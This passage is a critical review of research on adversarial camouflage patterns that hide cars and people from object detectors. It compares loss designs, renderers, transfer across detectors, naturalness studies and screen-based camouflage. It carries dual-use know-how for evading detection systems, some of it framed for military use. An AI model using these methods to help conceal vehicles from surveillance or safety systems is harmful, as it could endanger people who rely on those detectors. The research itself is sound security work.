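This objective does not require the pattern to resemble a picture or match the colours of the street. Each part of the vehicle's body can also have its own colours, unlike in CAMOU's repeated pattern.

Wang and colleagues tested FCA on 3,000 CARLA images, then on a toy car covered with printed paper. They used YOLOv3 to make the pattern and tested it only on other detectors. The scores below are P@0.5, the percentage of cars found, so a lower score means a more effective pattern.

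| Pattern | YOLOv5, simulated | Faster R-CNN, simulated | YOLOv5, toy car | Faster R-CNN, toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.07 | 86.04 | 100 | 88.89 |
| CAMOU | 74.01 | 69.64 | 72.22 | 44.44 |
| DAS | 72.58 | 62.11 | 100 | 65.28 |
| DAS over the whole body | 60.52 | 51.43 | 94.44 | 43.06 |
| FCA | 32.07 | 34.00 | 65.28 | 24.31 |

Two other detectors gave similar results. FCA lowered the score of SSD from 81.54% to 28.67% in simulation and from 78.47% to 29.17% on the toy car. For Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, the score fell from 89.24% to 30.80% and from 96.53% to 29.17%. (The paper's text swaps the toy-car figures for SSD and Faster R-CNN; those given here are from its table.)

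In simulation, FCA beat every other pattern by a wide margin, but on the toy car its advantage depended on the detector. YOLOv5 detected the car in 94 of 144 photographs with the FCA pattern and in 104 with the pattern from CAMOU, a 2018 method. FCA had looked more than twice as effective as CAMOU in the simulator. Against Faster R-CNN, FCA kept a lead of 20 percentage points on the toy car.

The toy-car test is small, and the paper does not describe it fully. It lists eight directions, three distances and three backgrounds, which make 72 combinations, but gives a total of 144 photographs. The total of 144 is probably right, because a score of 24.31% matches 35 out of 144 but no whole number out of 72. Perhaps the researchers photographed each combination twice.

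P@0.5 can also overstate how well the pattern hides a car. It counts a detection as a failure if the box covers too little of the car, and L_iou rewards patterns that cause this. A person checking the detector's output would still see a nearby box labelled "car".

### Why partial coverage fails

DAS paints only the roof, bonnet and doors, so, like a patch, it does little against a camera low behind the car. More optimisation cannot fix this, because the texture affects the loss only through pixels the camera can see. An obstacle in front of a painted door also weakens the attack by hiding the paint.

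To measure how much coverage matters, Wang and colleagues extended DAS over the whole body. In simulation this lowered YOLOv5's score by 12 points, from 72.58% to 60.52%. Switching from the extended DAS to FCA lowered it by another 28 points, so coverage helped but the choice of method made more difference. FCA's loss may not account for all 28 points, since DAS also has to preserve a recognisable picture and FCA does not. Wang and colleagues do not break down the DAS scores by direction, so their explanation about hidden paint is reasonable but untested.

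The Beihang researchers object that covering a whole vehicle is impractical. In their classifier tests, they restricted FCA to the same areas as their own pattern, and it lowered average accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 23 for DAS. They suggest that a pattern designed for a whole car works poorly when it covers only part of one. FCA's loss was also written for attacking a detector, not a classifier.

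Wang and colleagues tested FCA from all sides. They rendered 4,320 views of the car on a plain background, at six distances from 1.5 to 20 (they give no unit), and grouped them by distance and direction, with 90 images per group. Against YOLOv5, the attack success rate was at least 93% from every direction at the two shortest distances. It fell as low as 69% at distance 10, then rose to 100% from seven of eight directions at distance 20.

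That recovery is probably due to how attack success is measured. The rate excludes cars that the detector missed even without the pattern, and small, distant cars are easy to miss. At distance 15, one group of 90 images has a success rate of 80.85%, which can only be 38 out of 47, so YOLOv5 must have missed the unpainted car in the other 43. From the same direction at distance 5, the rate works out to 75 out of 89. The perfect scores at distance 20 could therefore come from only a handful of images.

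A test with obstacles in front of the car has the same weakness. At distance 5, FCA succeeded 62% of the time when the obstacle hid at most 30% of the car and 73% when it hid at least 70%. Hiding most of a car makes it harder to detect however it is painted, so the higher success rate is not evidence that the pattern works better behind obstacles.

### What each part of the loss contributes

Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they optimised the texture with parts of the loss removed. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

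| Loss | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness only | 46.16 | 49.69 | 61.87 | 42.83 |
| Overlap only | 90.96 | 55.84 | 71.19 | 54.87 |
| Class only | 82.83 | 65.25 | 73.20 | 67.97 |
| Class and objectness | 84.49 | 68.16 | 76.05 | 71.99 |
| All three | 88.59 | 73.54 | 79.38 | 75.60 |
| All three and smoothness | 87.67 | 72.11 | 78.42 | 75.16 |

The overlap term alone gave the best result against YOLOv5, a close relative of the detector used for optimisation, but it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The class term was the most useful single term against the other three detectors. Objectness alone was the weakest against every detector, even though lowering it should be enough to make YOLOv3 discard a box. Using all three terms was slightly less effective against YOLOv5 than using overlap alone, but at least 6 points better than any single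 term against each of the other detectors. Smoothness reduced the attack's effectiveness by at most 1.4 points, a small loss if it helps the pattern survive printing.

These rates don't match the main results for YOLOv5. If YOLOv5 found 92% of the unpainted cars and the pattern hid 88% of those, YOLOv5 would still find about 11% of all the cars. Even if it also found every car it had missed before, the total would be only 19%, while the figure in the main table is 32%. The ablation may have used different images or another confidence threshold. Its rows can still be compared with each other, but the 88% should not be used as FCA's overall success rate.

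The researchers then tried to improve transfer by collecting 4,932 images in which the pattern had failed against at least one of the four test detectors, and optimising further on those images, still with YOLOv3. Success against YOLOv5 rose by at most 2.4 points, and success against Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN fell slightly whichever failures they used, so the harder images did not make up for the lack of gradients from a different detector.

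Liu and colleagues, at Harbin Institute of Technology, argue that FCA attacks the final output efficiently but overfits to one detector, while DAS disturbs internal features that many networks share but doesn't directly control the output. In the FCA tests, however, even the full-body version of DAS did worse than FCA against all four detectors, which doesn't support the claimed advantage for DAS. Liu and colleagues' own method keeps the loop of CARLA scene, rendered car, mask and gradient. It optimises the texture on several detectors at once, using a loss that both suppresses the output and flattens the internal features.

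## What keeps a pattern working across weather, distance and unfamiliar detectors?

A pattern can overfit to the software that renders the car as well as to the detector, and FCA's pattern seems to have overfitted to the software. Suryanto's team in South Korea, which included two researchers from the state Agency for Defense Development, optimised a texture with FCA's method. They applied it to the same model of Audi in Unreal Engine 4, the game engine that CARLA runs on. YOLOv3 detected the car almost as well as it detected an unpainted one.

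### Light and weather that the renderer leaves out

The team repeated this test with DAS and with two methods of its own, DTA (Differentiable Transformation Attack, 2022) and its successor, ACTIVE. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision for "car" in per cent, so a lower score means a more effective pattern.

| Pattern | In the method's own renderer | In Unreal Engine 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.6 |
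| DAS | 88.6 | 96.1 |
| FCA | 52.1 | 92.3 |
| DTA | 16.9 | 42.0 |
| ACTIVE | 1.3 | 7.3 |

The renderer used to design the DAS and FCA patterns leaves out reflections off the car's metallic surface. In Unreal Engine, which includes them, these reflections hid most of both patterns. In a larger test with more camera positions, FCA lowered YOLOv3's score from 91% to 77%, but a random pattern lowered it to 70% and a simple camouflage pattern to 60%.

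FCA can still work on other surfaces. *RAUCA*, a paper from Harbin Institute of Technology, reports that YOLOv3's score fell from 77% to 49% when a printed FCA texture was stuck on a 1:12 model car. Printed stickers probably reflect less light than the simulated metallic paint.

DTA and ACTIVE get realistic lighting by training a neural network to imitate the game engine. The network takes a new texture and the engine's picture of a car, and predicts how the engine would draw the car with that texture, including shadows and reflections. CAMOU's imitation network, by contrast, predicted only a detection score.

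ACTIVE also replaced DTA's simple projection of a repeating square, which misplaced the pattern on curved panels. It uses triplanar mapping, which projects the square along three perpendicular directions. Each point on the surface takes its colour according to its position and the direction it faces, so the roof gets the projection from above, the doors get one from the side, and a sloping panel gets a blend. Because this mapping doesn't depend on the layout of one car's texture file, the team could optimise a single pattern on five cars and test it on five others.

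On those five new cars, still in simulation, the pattern lowered YOLOv3's score from 86% to 23% and the newer YOLOv7's from 93% to 42%. When the team tested the method's parts separately, the score with ACTIVE's new loss alone was 60.1%, almost the same as the 60.5% with DTA's loss. Adding triplanar mapping lowered the score to 43.7%, and adding random changes of size, position, brightness and contrast lowered it to 22.5%.

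Physical tests used two 3D-printed 1:10 models of a Tesla, one plain and one patterned. YOLOv3's score fell from 91% on the plain model to 9% on the patterned one, while YOLOv7's fell only from 95% to 49%. The team did not build a third model with a random pattern for comparison.

RAUCA's designers objected that ACTIVE's projection during optimisation differs slightly from the one the engine applies in the test. They went back to a texture made for one particular car, which the older renderer can place accurately, and added the missing light separately. A network takes an engine picture of the same car in white, in the same position and weather, and produces two maps, A and B. The program then calculates each pixel as

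rendered colour × A + B.

In an invented example, a foggy evening multiplies each pixel's brightness by A = 0.5 and then adds B = 0.2. A bright pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.6, and a dark one of 0.2 becomes 0.3. The contrast between them halves from 0.6 to 0.3, and the optimiser has to find a pattern that still fools the detector.

RAUCA also trains the pattern on the group's images with different sun heights and fog densities. An ablation measures YOLOv3's average precision with and without each change.

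| Training images | Older renderer | RAUCA's renderer |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 60% | 42% |
| 16 kinds of weather | 64% | 30% |

With the older renderer, training on more weather conditions made the pattern slightly worse. The designers say the images became less realistic because the street changed with the weather while the lighting on the car stayed the same. Weather training helped only once the renderer could show the weather's effect on the paint.

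Across the simulated weather, RAUCA lowered YOLOv3's score from 70% to 30%, compared with 44% for ACTIVE. Against YOLOX, a detector neither pattern was made for, they performed almost equally, lowering the score from 90% to 61% and 63%. On 1:12 models, RAUCA's clearest advantage was at night, when YOLOv3 scored 14% with its pattern and 24% with ACTIVE's. In fog from a smoke machine, however, the detector scored 20% with RAUCA's pattern and 16% with each of the South Korean patterns. This is odd because RAUCA was the only method trained on fog, but its designers say they could not keep the smoke equally dense.

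In *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, the same group fixed a fault that had left many points of the texture at their random starting colours. They also added camera positions, changed the sun heights and replaced the simulated car paint with a surface like that of their printed stickers. The average score of six detectors was 23% against a pattern trained in one kind of weather, 17% against one trained on the original weather images and 8% against one trained on the new images. The drop from 17% to 8% can't be credited to weather alone, because the new images differed in several ways.

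This version also did well on other objects in simulation, lowering the average score for an aeroplane from 95% to 16%. In simulated weather that the pattern had not been trained on, the six detectors averaged 8% with this pattern, 23% with ACTIVE and 73% for the plain car. Its lead over ACTIVE shrank from 15 points to 5 on physical 1:12 models, where the averages across sunlight, shade and dim light were 45% with this pattern, 50% with ACTIVE and 92% for the plain car.

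PGA, from Sun Yat-sen University's Shenzhen campus, replaces the simulator's hand-built car and street with a reconstruction from photographs. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs. Each blob has the shape

g(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is its centre and Σ sets how far it stretches in each direction. Software adjusts the blobs until pictures of the cloud match the photographs. The pictures are realistic and quick to draw, and every step has a derivative, so an optimiser can then change the colours of the blobs on the car.

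The group's follow-up, *R-PGA*, describes a serious flaw in this approach. Ordinary splatting records highlights by letting a blob's colour vary with the viewing direction. The optimiser can therefore give the same spot on a door one colour from the front and another from the side, which ordinary paint cannot do. R-PGA stores the paint's own colour separately from its shine and the light falling on it, and optimises only the paint colour. It can then redraw the car under different lighting.

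In a CARLA test with 4,320 images per pattern, six detectors averaged 61% on the unpainted car, 16% with PGA and 7% with R-PGA. When the researchers printed the patterns for a 1:24 model Audi, R-PGA's average was 6 points lower than the best rival's.

### Views that call for different colours

Liang and colleagues keep the updates for different views from cancelling out by starting with the hardest view. If that view gives the gradient g₁, the program removes from the next gradient, g₂, the part that lies along g₁:

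g₂′ = g₂ − [(g₂ · g₁) / ‖g₁‖²] g₁.

For a texture with only two values, suppose the hardest view gives g₁ = (2, 0) and an easier one gives g₂ = (−1, 1). Their ordinary average is (0.5, 0.5), so the easier view has cancelled half of the harder view's correction. The formula changes g₂ to (0, 1) and the average to (1, 0.5), which keeps the harder view's correction intact. However, the easier view no longer affects the first value and may get worse. If two views agree, the same step prevents the program from counting their shared correction twice.

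In simulation, this and the copying of updates to neighbouring texture points, which helps with distant cars, raised the average attack success rate over earlier methods by 13 percentage points across distances and 11 across angles.

Some views stay difficult whatever the pattern. R-PGA's designers mapped the failures of three earlier methods and found them at similar combinations of camera height and direction. They attribute this to the car's shape and its unpainted parts. Their program keeps a difficulty score s for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and updates it whenever that combination comes up:

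new s = 0.5 × old s + 0.5 × current loss.

It picks combination i with a probability proportional to exp(s_i), where s_i is the combination's running score, so a combination with a score of 2 comes up about 2.7 times as often as one with a score of 1. Using a running score prevents a single unlucky picture from dominating the choice.

### Flat prints on curved bodies

A simulator can colour a curved surface exactly, but a flat print stretches or compresses when someone applies it to one. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called PAV-Camou. The method first adjusts the flat layout of the car's surface to reduce stretching, though some distortion always remains. It then optimises the pattern on that layout, so that the printed sheet closely matches the simulated one.

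They also use CARLA to render the car's glass and wheels along with the street, so the differentiable renderer draws only the patterned panels.

They tested both ideas on a 1:20 scale model of a Chevrolet Impala, filmed as it turned on a platform. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector found the car. The pattern was made for Faster R-CNN, so the other two columns measure how well it transfers to other detectors.

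| Pattern | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 62.5 | 84.1 |
| Random | 81.8 | 44.3 | 95.5 |
| PAV-Camou | 9.1 | 1.1 | 70.5 |
| PAV-Camou without the adjusted layout | 45.5 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| PAV-Camou without CARLA's rendering | 50.0 | 78.4 | 77.3 |

Removing either part made the attack on YOLOv3 fail, and the detector found the car more often than when it was plain. The effect is surprisingly large for distortions that, according to the paper, people can hardly see. All these percentages match whole numbers of frames out of 88. Chance variation between frames can't explain a gap of 78 percentage points, but a flaw in one print could contribute to it.

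Simulation can greatly overstate how well a pattern works. The pattern succeeded against the SSD detector 87% of the time in simulation, but SSD still found the model car in 70.5% of frames.

The comparison with other methods is less convincing. Liu and colleagues printed rendered pictures of the rival textures and cut them to fit the same panels, which put methods designed for full coverage at a disadvantage. In simulation, the army colleges' 2022 method succeeded against Faster R-CNN 54% of the time on those panels and 79% over the whole body, compared with 90% for PAV-Camou. The images also exclude camera angles steeper than 45 degrees, because the detectors often miss even plain cars from there, and one labelled the car a mobile phone. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the camouflage would perform against a drone looking straight down.

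For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, researchers projected camouflaged images onto physical models attached to a white board, instead of printing them, and photographed the result with a phone. Detection confidence fell clearly, but projection tests only how well the colours survive, not whether a printed sheet would fit the vehicle's body.

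### Detectors that the designer did not attack

Two detectors can both recognise a car while relying on different details. Optimising a pattern against only one detector exploits anything that lowers that detector's score, including quirks that other detectors don't share.

The type of network is a poor guide to how well a pattern will transfer. Suryanto's team tested two detectors built with transformers, a design that relates distant parts of an image to each other. ACTIVE lowered the score of one, Deformable DETR, from 84% to 15%, but lowered the other, PVT, only from 89% to 52%. A random pattern alone lowered Deformable DETR's score to 48%, so some of what looks like transfer may just be a detector's difficulty with unusual paint.

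Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *PhyCamo*, try to avoid such quirks by attacking an earlier stage of the network. A detector's encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers before later stages draw any boxes. Their method, published in 2025, uses contrastive learning, which trains on pairs of similar and dissimilar examples. It pushes the list for the painted car towards the list for the same road with no car, and away from the list for the plain car. The program also changes each picture at random before encoding it, then reverses the change in the output, to suppress features specific to one network. (The printed formula adds a term that should fall to one that should rise, so a minus sign is probably missing.)

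PhyCamo's pattern was made for YOLOv3 and tested against other detectors in simulation. It succeeded against YOLOv5 78% of the time, 21 points more than the best rival. Its lead was no more than 3 points against RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, and against Deformable DETR it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 88% for NUDT's separable-attention method. Its only large lead was therefore against YOLOv5, a close relative of YOLOv3, where transfer should be easiest.

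In a physical test on a 1:64 model Audi, the same pattern succeeded 75% of the time against both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, compared with 53% and 68% for the best rivals. The paper's text gives an average of 90% for YOLOv3, which doesn't match its table. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the rivals mainly from their loss functions, and for ACTIVE they used the older renderer, which lacks the realistic lighting that was one of ACTIVE's main advantages. The test therefore compares loss functions more than complete methods. They acknowledge that PhyCamo cannot cope with the way the texture blurs as the camera's distance changes. They also collected 900 images of a model tank, but the main paper reports only the car results.

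Another approach is to attack several detectors at once. Simply adding up their losses can lead to quick progress against some detectors and little against the rest. In *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) adjust each detector's weight during optimisation, using one factor that compares progress across the detectors and another that tracks how each detector's own loss is changing.

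Most of the tests involve patches on people. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, Faster R-CNN scored 41% with equal weights and 15% with adjusted ones. DETR's score fell from 39% to 9%, although it was apparently not among the detectors attacked. In videos of printed patches, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 34% to 17%.

The evidence for vehicles is thinner. Yan and colleagues compare their method with DAS on pictures of cars. In what appear to be the results of that test, their method leads by 0.5 to 8 points on six detectors. Faster R-CNN scored 33% with the new pattern and 39% with DAS. The joint optimisation from Harbin described in the previous section applies the same general idea to whole-vehicle textures.

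Newer detectors may be much harder to fool. R-PGA tested DINO, which it classes as a vision foundation model, meaning a large network trained for general use. In simulation, DINO scored 90% on the unpainted car and still scored between 77% and 89% when the car wore FCA, DTA, ACTIVE, RAUCA or one of two newer patterns, all made for YOLOv3. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that PAV-Camou had a 99% success rate against a detector of the same name. The two papers may have used different versions, and in the PAV-Camou test even a random texture succeeded 47% of the time.

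### Results in other groups' tests

Several of these patterns appear in more than one group's experiments. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision in per cent from four simulated tests. The third column gives results for weather that was absent from training.

| Pattern | Suryanto | *RAUCA* | Extended *RAUCA* paper | *R-PGA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 70.0 | 59.1 | 52.5 |
| FCA | 76.9 | 55.5 | 35.7 | 49.8 |
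| DTA | 33.3 | 50.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| ACTIVE | 19.5 | 43.9 | 17.6 | 19.3 |
| RAUCA | – | 30.4 | 9.8 | 18.7 |
| Improved RAUCA | – | – | 1.2 | 11.2 |

The methods rank in the same order in every test, which supports the view that realistic lighting matters. The gains vary much more in size. RAUCA beat ACTIVE by 14 points in its designers' first test but by less than 1 point in R-PGA's test.

The improved RAUCA held up better. In R-PGA's test, it averaged 13% across six detectors, compared with 16% for PGA and 24% for ACTIVE (lower is better). PGA was the testers' own earlier method, so they had no incentive to favor RAUCA.

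Gradient calibration averaged 18% there, ahead of ACTIVE and the original RAUCA, but this isn't an independent check because three of the method's designers also worked on R-PGA. None of the four tests includes PAV-Camou or PhyCamo, so the evidence for those two comes from their designers' own comparisons.

All four tests also used the CARLA simulator, so we can't conclude from their agreement that the ranking would hold on a real car. The physical tests of ACTIVE, RAUCA, PAV-Camou, R-PGA and PhyCamo used scale models, the largest of which was a tenth of full size.

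## Can a pattern fool the detector without catching a person's eye?

The rankings so far measure only what detectors miss, and the patterns that do best can be obvious to a person. *CNCA*, from Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, attributes this to methods that choose each pixel's colour freely, which produces vivid textures.

Some designers make the pattern resemble something people expect to see on a car. *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *itasha*, cars covered in anime characters, which attract attention but which people take for decoration. Other designers match the colours of the surroundings so that the vehicle is harder to find. Papers tend to call both approaches "naturalness", although a plain white saloon in a desert looks ordinary and is still easy to see. Looking ordinary is enough on a city street, but a vehicle hiding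 in a field has to match its surroundings.

### How natural do the patterns look?

Many claims that an attack looks natural have had little evidence to support them. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that emphasised how natural or stealthy their attack was. Eleven of these included no experiment to support the claim. Five reported human evaluations, but their procedures differed widely.

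Researchers from Beihang and Tsinghua universities compared five attacks with harmless decorative paint and with no pattern, using a car rendered in the CARLA driving simulator. They rendered each of the seven versions against two backgrounds, at two light levels, and from eight camera pitches, four directions and three distances, for a total of 2,688 images. They recruited 126 people on campus, who viewed images for 2.5 seconds each while an eye tracker followed their gaze, then rated how natural each one looked from 1 to 5. At least ten people rated each image.

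The plain car averaged 3.93, and the best-rated attack, an older method called MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. DAS, the Beihang pattern built around a smiling face, scored lower than MeshAdv, although its designers had presented it as natural. Three of those designers co-wrote the benchmark, so the low score did not come from a rival group. Even the plain car scored well below 5, which suggests that people marked down the simulator's graphics as well as the paint.

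Replacing the smiling face in DAS's pattern with a cat raised its rating by 5%, and replacing the bird in Huang and colleagues' pattern with a cat raised that one by 8%. Viewing conditions mattered more, changing ratings by up to 35%. Images looked more natural from farther away, in brighter light and with the camera level. Conditions could also reverse a ranking. Huang and colleagues' pattern was rated higher than AdvCam, which disguises an attack in a chosen artistic style, over the whole set but lower at 10 metres. Images taken from a few flattering positions are therefore weak evidence that a pattern looks natural.

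People gave lower naturalness ratings when their gaze stayed on the vehicle or concentrated on a small area. DAS was designed to escape human attention, but viewers' gaze behaved no differently with it than with the other attacks. However, the viewers knew they were judging naturalness and didn't have to search for the car, so the ratings are good evidence of which paint jobs look odd but only weakly indicate how long an analyst would take to find a painted vehicle.

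Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict the ratings, which would save designers from recruiting volunteers for every new pattern. The rank correlation between its predictions and people's ratings was 0.75 on the simulated images but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs.

### Matching the background before attacking the detector

Sun and colleagues, at the Defense Innovation Institute, aim for blending in. Their dual camouflage has two stages. In the first, the program paints the whole object so as to reduce the mean squared error (MSE) between pictures of the object and pictures of the scene. MSE is the average of the squared differences between matching pixels, so a lower value means closer colours. In the second stage, the program repaints some or all of the surface to minimise

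L = L_obj + λ₁ Σ [(T_g − T_l) · M]² + λ₂ L_smooth.

L_obj is YOLOv3's objectness score, T_g is the texture from the first stage, T_l is the new texture, and M marks the areas that can be repainted. The middle term keeps the new colours close to the old ones. Raising λ₁ improved the match with the background but weakened the attack.

Their main tests use a simulated person in three landscapes that they describe as common in military applications. The table gives the percentage of images in which YOLOv3 detected the person, with the MSE in brackets. A camouflage designer wants both numbers to be low.

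| Pattern | Winter valley | Forest | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (858) | 100 (729) | 100 (1,377) |
| CAMOU | 65 (1,528) | 78 (1,393) | 57 (2,019) |
| First stage only | 73 (252) | 69 (169) | 30 (118) |
| Both stages | 25 (327) | 24 (299) | 10 (525) |

Background matching alone fooled the detector some of the time, most often in the desert. Adding the second stage hid the figure far more often but made the colours match the landscape less closely. MSE rose by 30% in the winter valley and by 77% in the forest, and it more than quadrupled in the desert. Sun and colleagues conclude that the second stage does not impair naturalness, which is hard to accept for the desert. The pattern was also less effective against Faster R-CNN, a detector it was not made for, which still found the figure in 51% to 77% of the images, depending on the landscape.

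MSE is a poor measure of how easily a person would notice an object. Suppose the background has narrow dark and light stripes, with brightness values of 40 and 160 in equal amounts. An object painted a flat 100 differs from every background pixel by 60, so its MSE is 3,600. An object with the same stripes, but out of line with the background's, differs by 120 at half the pixels and matches at the rest, so its MSE is 7,200. The flat grey object has half the MSE, which would make it the better camouflaged of the two, but a person would pick it out immediately.

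The second stage can repaint only part of the body. To choose which of the virtual person's 1,840 small surfaces to repaint, the designers use differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. The program starts with 20 random selections of surfaces. In each of ten rounds, it mixes and alters them to make new ones, runs the attack on each and keeps whichever does better. In one test, 800 surfaces chosen this way gave an attack success rate of 67%, compared with 59% for 800 chosen at random and 65% for 1,600 chosen at random. A good selection can therefore halve the number of repainted surfaces without weakening the attack.

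Another version computes a separate background pattern for each scene but uses the same set of adversarial areas in all of them. Sun and colleagues cite a colour-changing robot as the inspiration. This adaptive version lowered MSE by only about 10 and usually weakened the attack slightly.

### Patterns from image generators

A diffusion model is a network that turns random noise into a picture through a series of small corrections. *CNCA* uses one that others had trained on ordinary pictures, gives it a written prompt and searches for an output that also defeats the detector. Limiting the search to images the model can produce avoids much of the coloured noise that results from optimising pixels freely. In the group's user studies, people found the results significantly more natural than earlier patterns. *CNCA* describes its attack strength as competitive, a more modest claim than most papers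 in this field make.

The Northwestern Polytechnical University method, FPA (Flexible Physical-camouflage Attack), also uses a diffusion generator but adjusts the generator's weights during the attack. The renderer varies the lighting and the shine of the surface. The generator produces the texture as a flat sheet, so it can be printed as stickers for the painted panels.

*Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* adds a "concealment constraint" to tie the colours to the background. The program takes the background's average colour c, sets a permitted variation r on either side, and minimises the average over all pixels T of

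(T − (c − r))² + (T − (c + r))².

The designers present this as a range of acceptable colours, but the formula penalises any departure from the middle of the range. Multiplied out, it equals 2(T − c)² + 2r², and since 2r² is constant, the width of the range does not affect the resulting colour. If c is 100 and r is 20, the penalty is 800 for a pixel at 100 and 1,600 for a pixel at 120, which is still inside the range. The constraint pulls every part of the car towards one average colour, which may not occur anywhere in a scene of green grass and grey road.

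FPA is a strong attack in simulation. On FCA's set of city images, an FPA pattern made for YOLOv5 lowered that detector's average precision from 98% to 9%. RAUCA lowered it to 15% and FCA to 56%, but those patterns were made for YOLOv3, which gives FPA an advantage. Cascade R-CNN, which none of the patterns was made for, still had an average precision of 51% against FPA.

FPA also needs few pictures of the place where the car will stand. A version that used 20 empty backgrounds instead of FCA's 12,500 training images lowered YOLOv5's score to 10%, almost as far. For the concealment work, the researchers collected just 50 training photographs each of grassland, desert and highway. Retuning a pattern for a new area could therefore be quick, although repainting the vehicle would still be slow.

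### A language model as judge

Xie and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, build human opinion into the optimisation. Their method, UYE, first matches the pattern to the background, as in the first stage of Sun and colleagues' method. It then alters the pattern to draw a general-purpose vision network's attention away from the car, while a second network scores how natural each picture looks.

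The team trained that second network on ratings of 5,000 images by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Before that, twenty volunteers and GPT-4o rated the same pictures of seven existing patterns. With a simple request, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the volunteers'. The correlation rose to 0.93 when the researchers asked the model to work in steps and gave it examples of natural and unnatural vehicles. The 0.93 was calculated from seven averages, one for each pattern, so agreement on any single picture could be much looser.

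The table gives results from simulation. Higher scores from volunteers and GPT-4o mean a more natural look. Predicted gaze comes from DeepGaze, a model that predicts where people look, and a lower value means less attention on the car. The last two columns show average precision in per cent.

| Pattern | Volunteers | GPT-4o | Predicted gaze | YOLOv8 | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.23 | 0.244 | 55.6 | 60.6 |
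| Background match only | – | 5.60 | 0.272 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| FCA | 3.73 | 3.99 | 0.393 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Dual camouflage | 6.13 | 5.10 | 0.340 | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| UYE | 6.02 | 5.86 | 0.360 | 21.8 | 12.0 |

Volunteers rated UYE as far more natural than FCA and about as natural as dual camouflage, and UYE hid the car from YOLOv8 about as well as FCA did. This is the best sign in these experiments that a designer can make a pattern much more natural while keeping the attack about as strong as FCA's. The naturalness terms still weakened the attack. With both switched off, the same method pushed YOLOv8 down to 12% and Grounding DINO to 4%, and GPT-4o's score fell to 3.78.

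GPT-4o's ratings are less trustworthy than the volunteers'. GPT-4o rated UYE as more natural than both an unpainted car and the background match that UYE started from. People are unlikely to see an adversarial pattern that way, and DeepGaze predicts that UYE draws more attention than either. The optimiser was set up to raise the score given by a network trained on GPT-4o's ratings, so it probably found colours that GPT-4o in particular rates highly.

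Xie and colleagues then stuck printed patterns on a toy truck and photographed it on asphalt. YOLOv8 scored 74% on the bare truck, 84% with UYE and 90% with the background match alone, so both patterns made the truck easier to detect. Grounding DINO's score fell from 92% on the bare truck to 80% with UYE. The trade-off between evading detection and looking natural, which had seemed manageable in the simulator, was obvious on the toy. DAS was the most effective pattern against both detectors, with scores of 72% for YOLOv8 and 62% for Grounding DINO, but it had the lowest naturalness score of all the patterns.

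### CephCam and camouflage on screens

Paint can match only one kind of background. Researchers at Tsinghua and Peking universities addressed this with CephCam, which they published in *Nature Communications* on 26 October 2026. According to SecurityLab's Russian news report *Невидим для человека и для ИИ* ("Invisible to humans and to AI", 2026), cameras record the surroundings, software picks out the dominant colours, and an algorithm computes a pattern that fits those colours and also lowers detectors' scores. Screens on the object display the pattern, and the system can compute a new one when the surroundings change.

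The team first tested CephCam on simulated cars in a city, a forest, a desert, on a beach, in snow and at night, using 1,000 images per setting and testing every rival pattern under the same conditions. The detectors included YOLOv9, YOLOX, YOLO11, Cascade R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, DETR and DINO. As in earlier studies, a pattern optimised against one detector worked less well against unfamiliar ones. The researchers therefore optimised against several together, which improved results against detectors not used in the optimisation. According to SecurityLab, cars with CephCam were harder to detect than cars with the rival patterns, and CephCam still fitted the background. Copying only the background's colours helped hide cars from people but did not reliably fool the software.

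In one experiment, 107 volunteers rated on a seven-point scale how well cars with different patterns blended in. In another, a separate group of 112 searched for the cars in pictures of various landscapes. They found significantly fewer CephCam cars than cars with the strongest alternative patterns, and took longer to respond. The search is better evidence of concealment than any of the ratings described above because it directly measures whether people find the car. But it still used pictures on a display, and people trained to look for vehicles might do better.

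The physical prototype is a 1:12 model of a Land Rover. It has three OLED screens across its bonnet, doors and roof, and a camera at the top of the windscreen. A computing module on the model runs the screens and exchanges data with an external server, which does the heavy calculations on ten Nvidia RTX 3080 graphics cards.

A test on a model this small can't show whether the idea would work on a real vehicle. Full-size panels would have 144 times the area and, at the same brightness, use about 144 times the power. They would probably also need to be brighter. Dry sand in full sun has a luminance of roughly 10,000 candelas per square metre, several times what most OLED panels can sustain over a whole screen, so at midday in a desert the panels would look like dark rectangles. Glass also reflects the sun and sky, and screens on a working vehicle would have to survive mud, stones and vibration.

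A camera at the windscreen captures mostly what is ahead of the car. But to blend in, a door has to match what the observer sees behind the car, and the roof has to match the ground as it looks from a drone. One camera may be enough in snow or desert, where every direction looks alike, but a car between a hedge and a brick wall would need several cameras and a guess about where the observer is.

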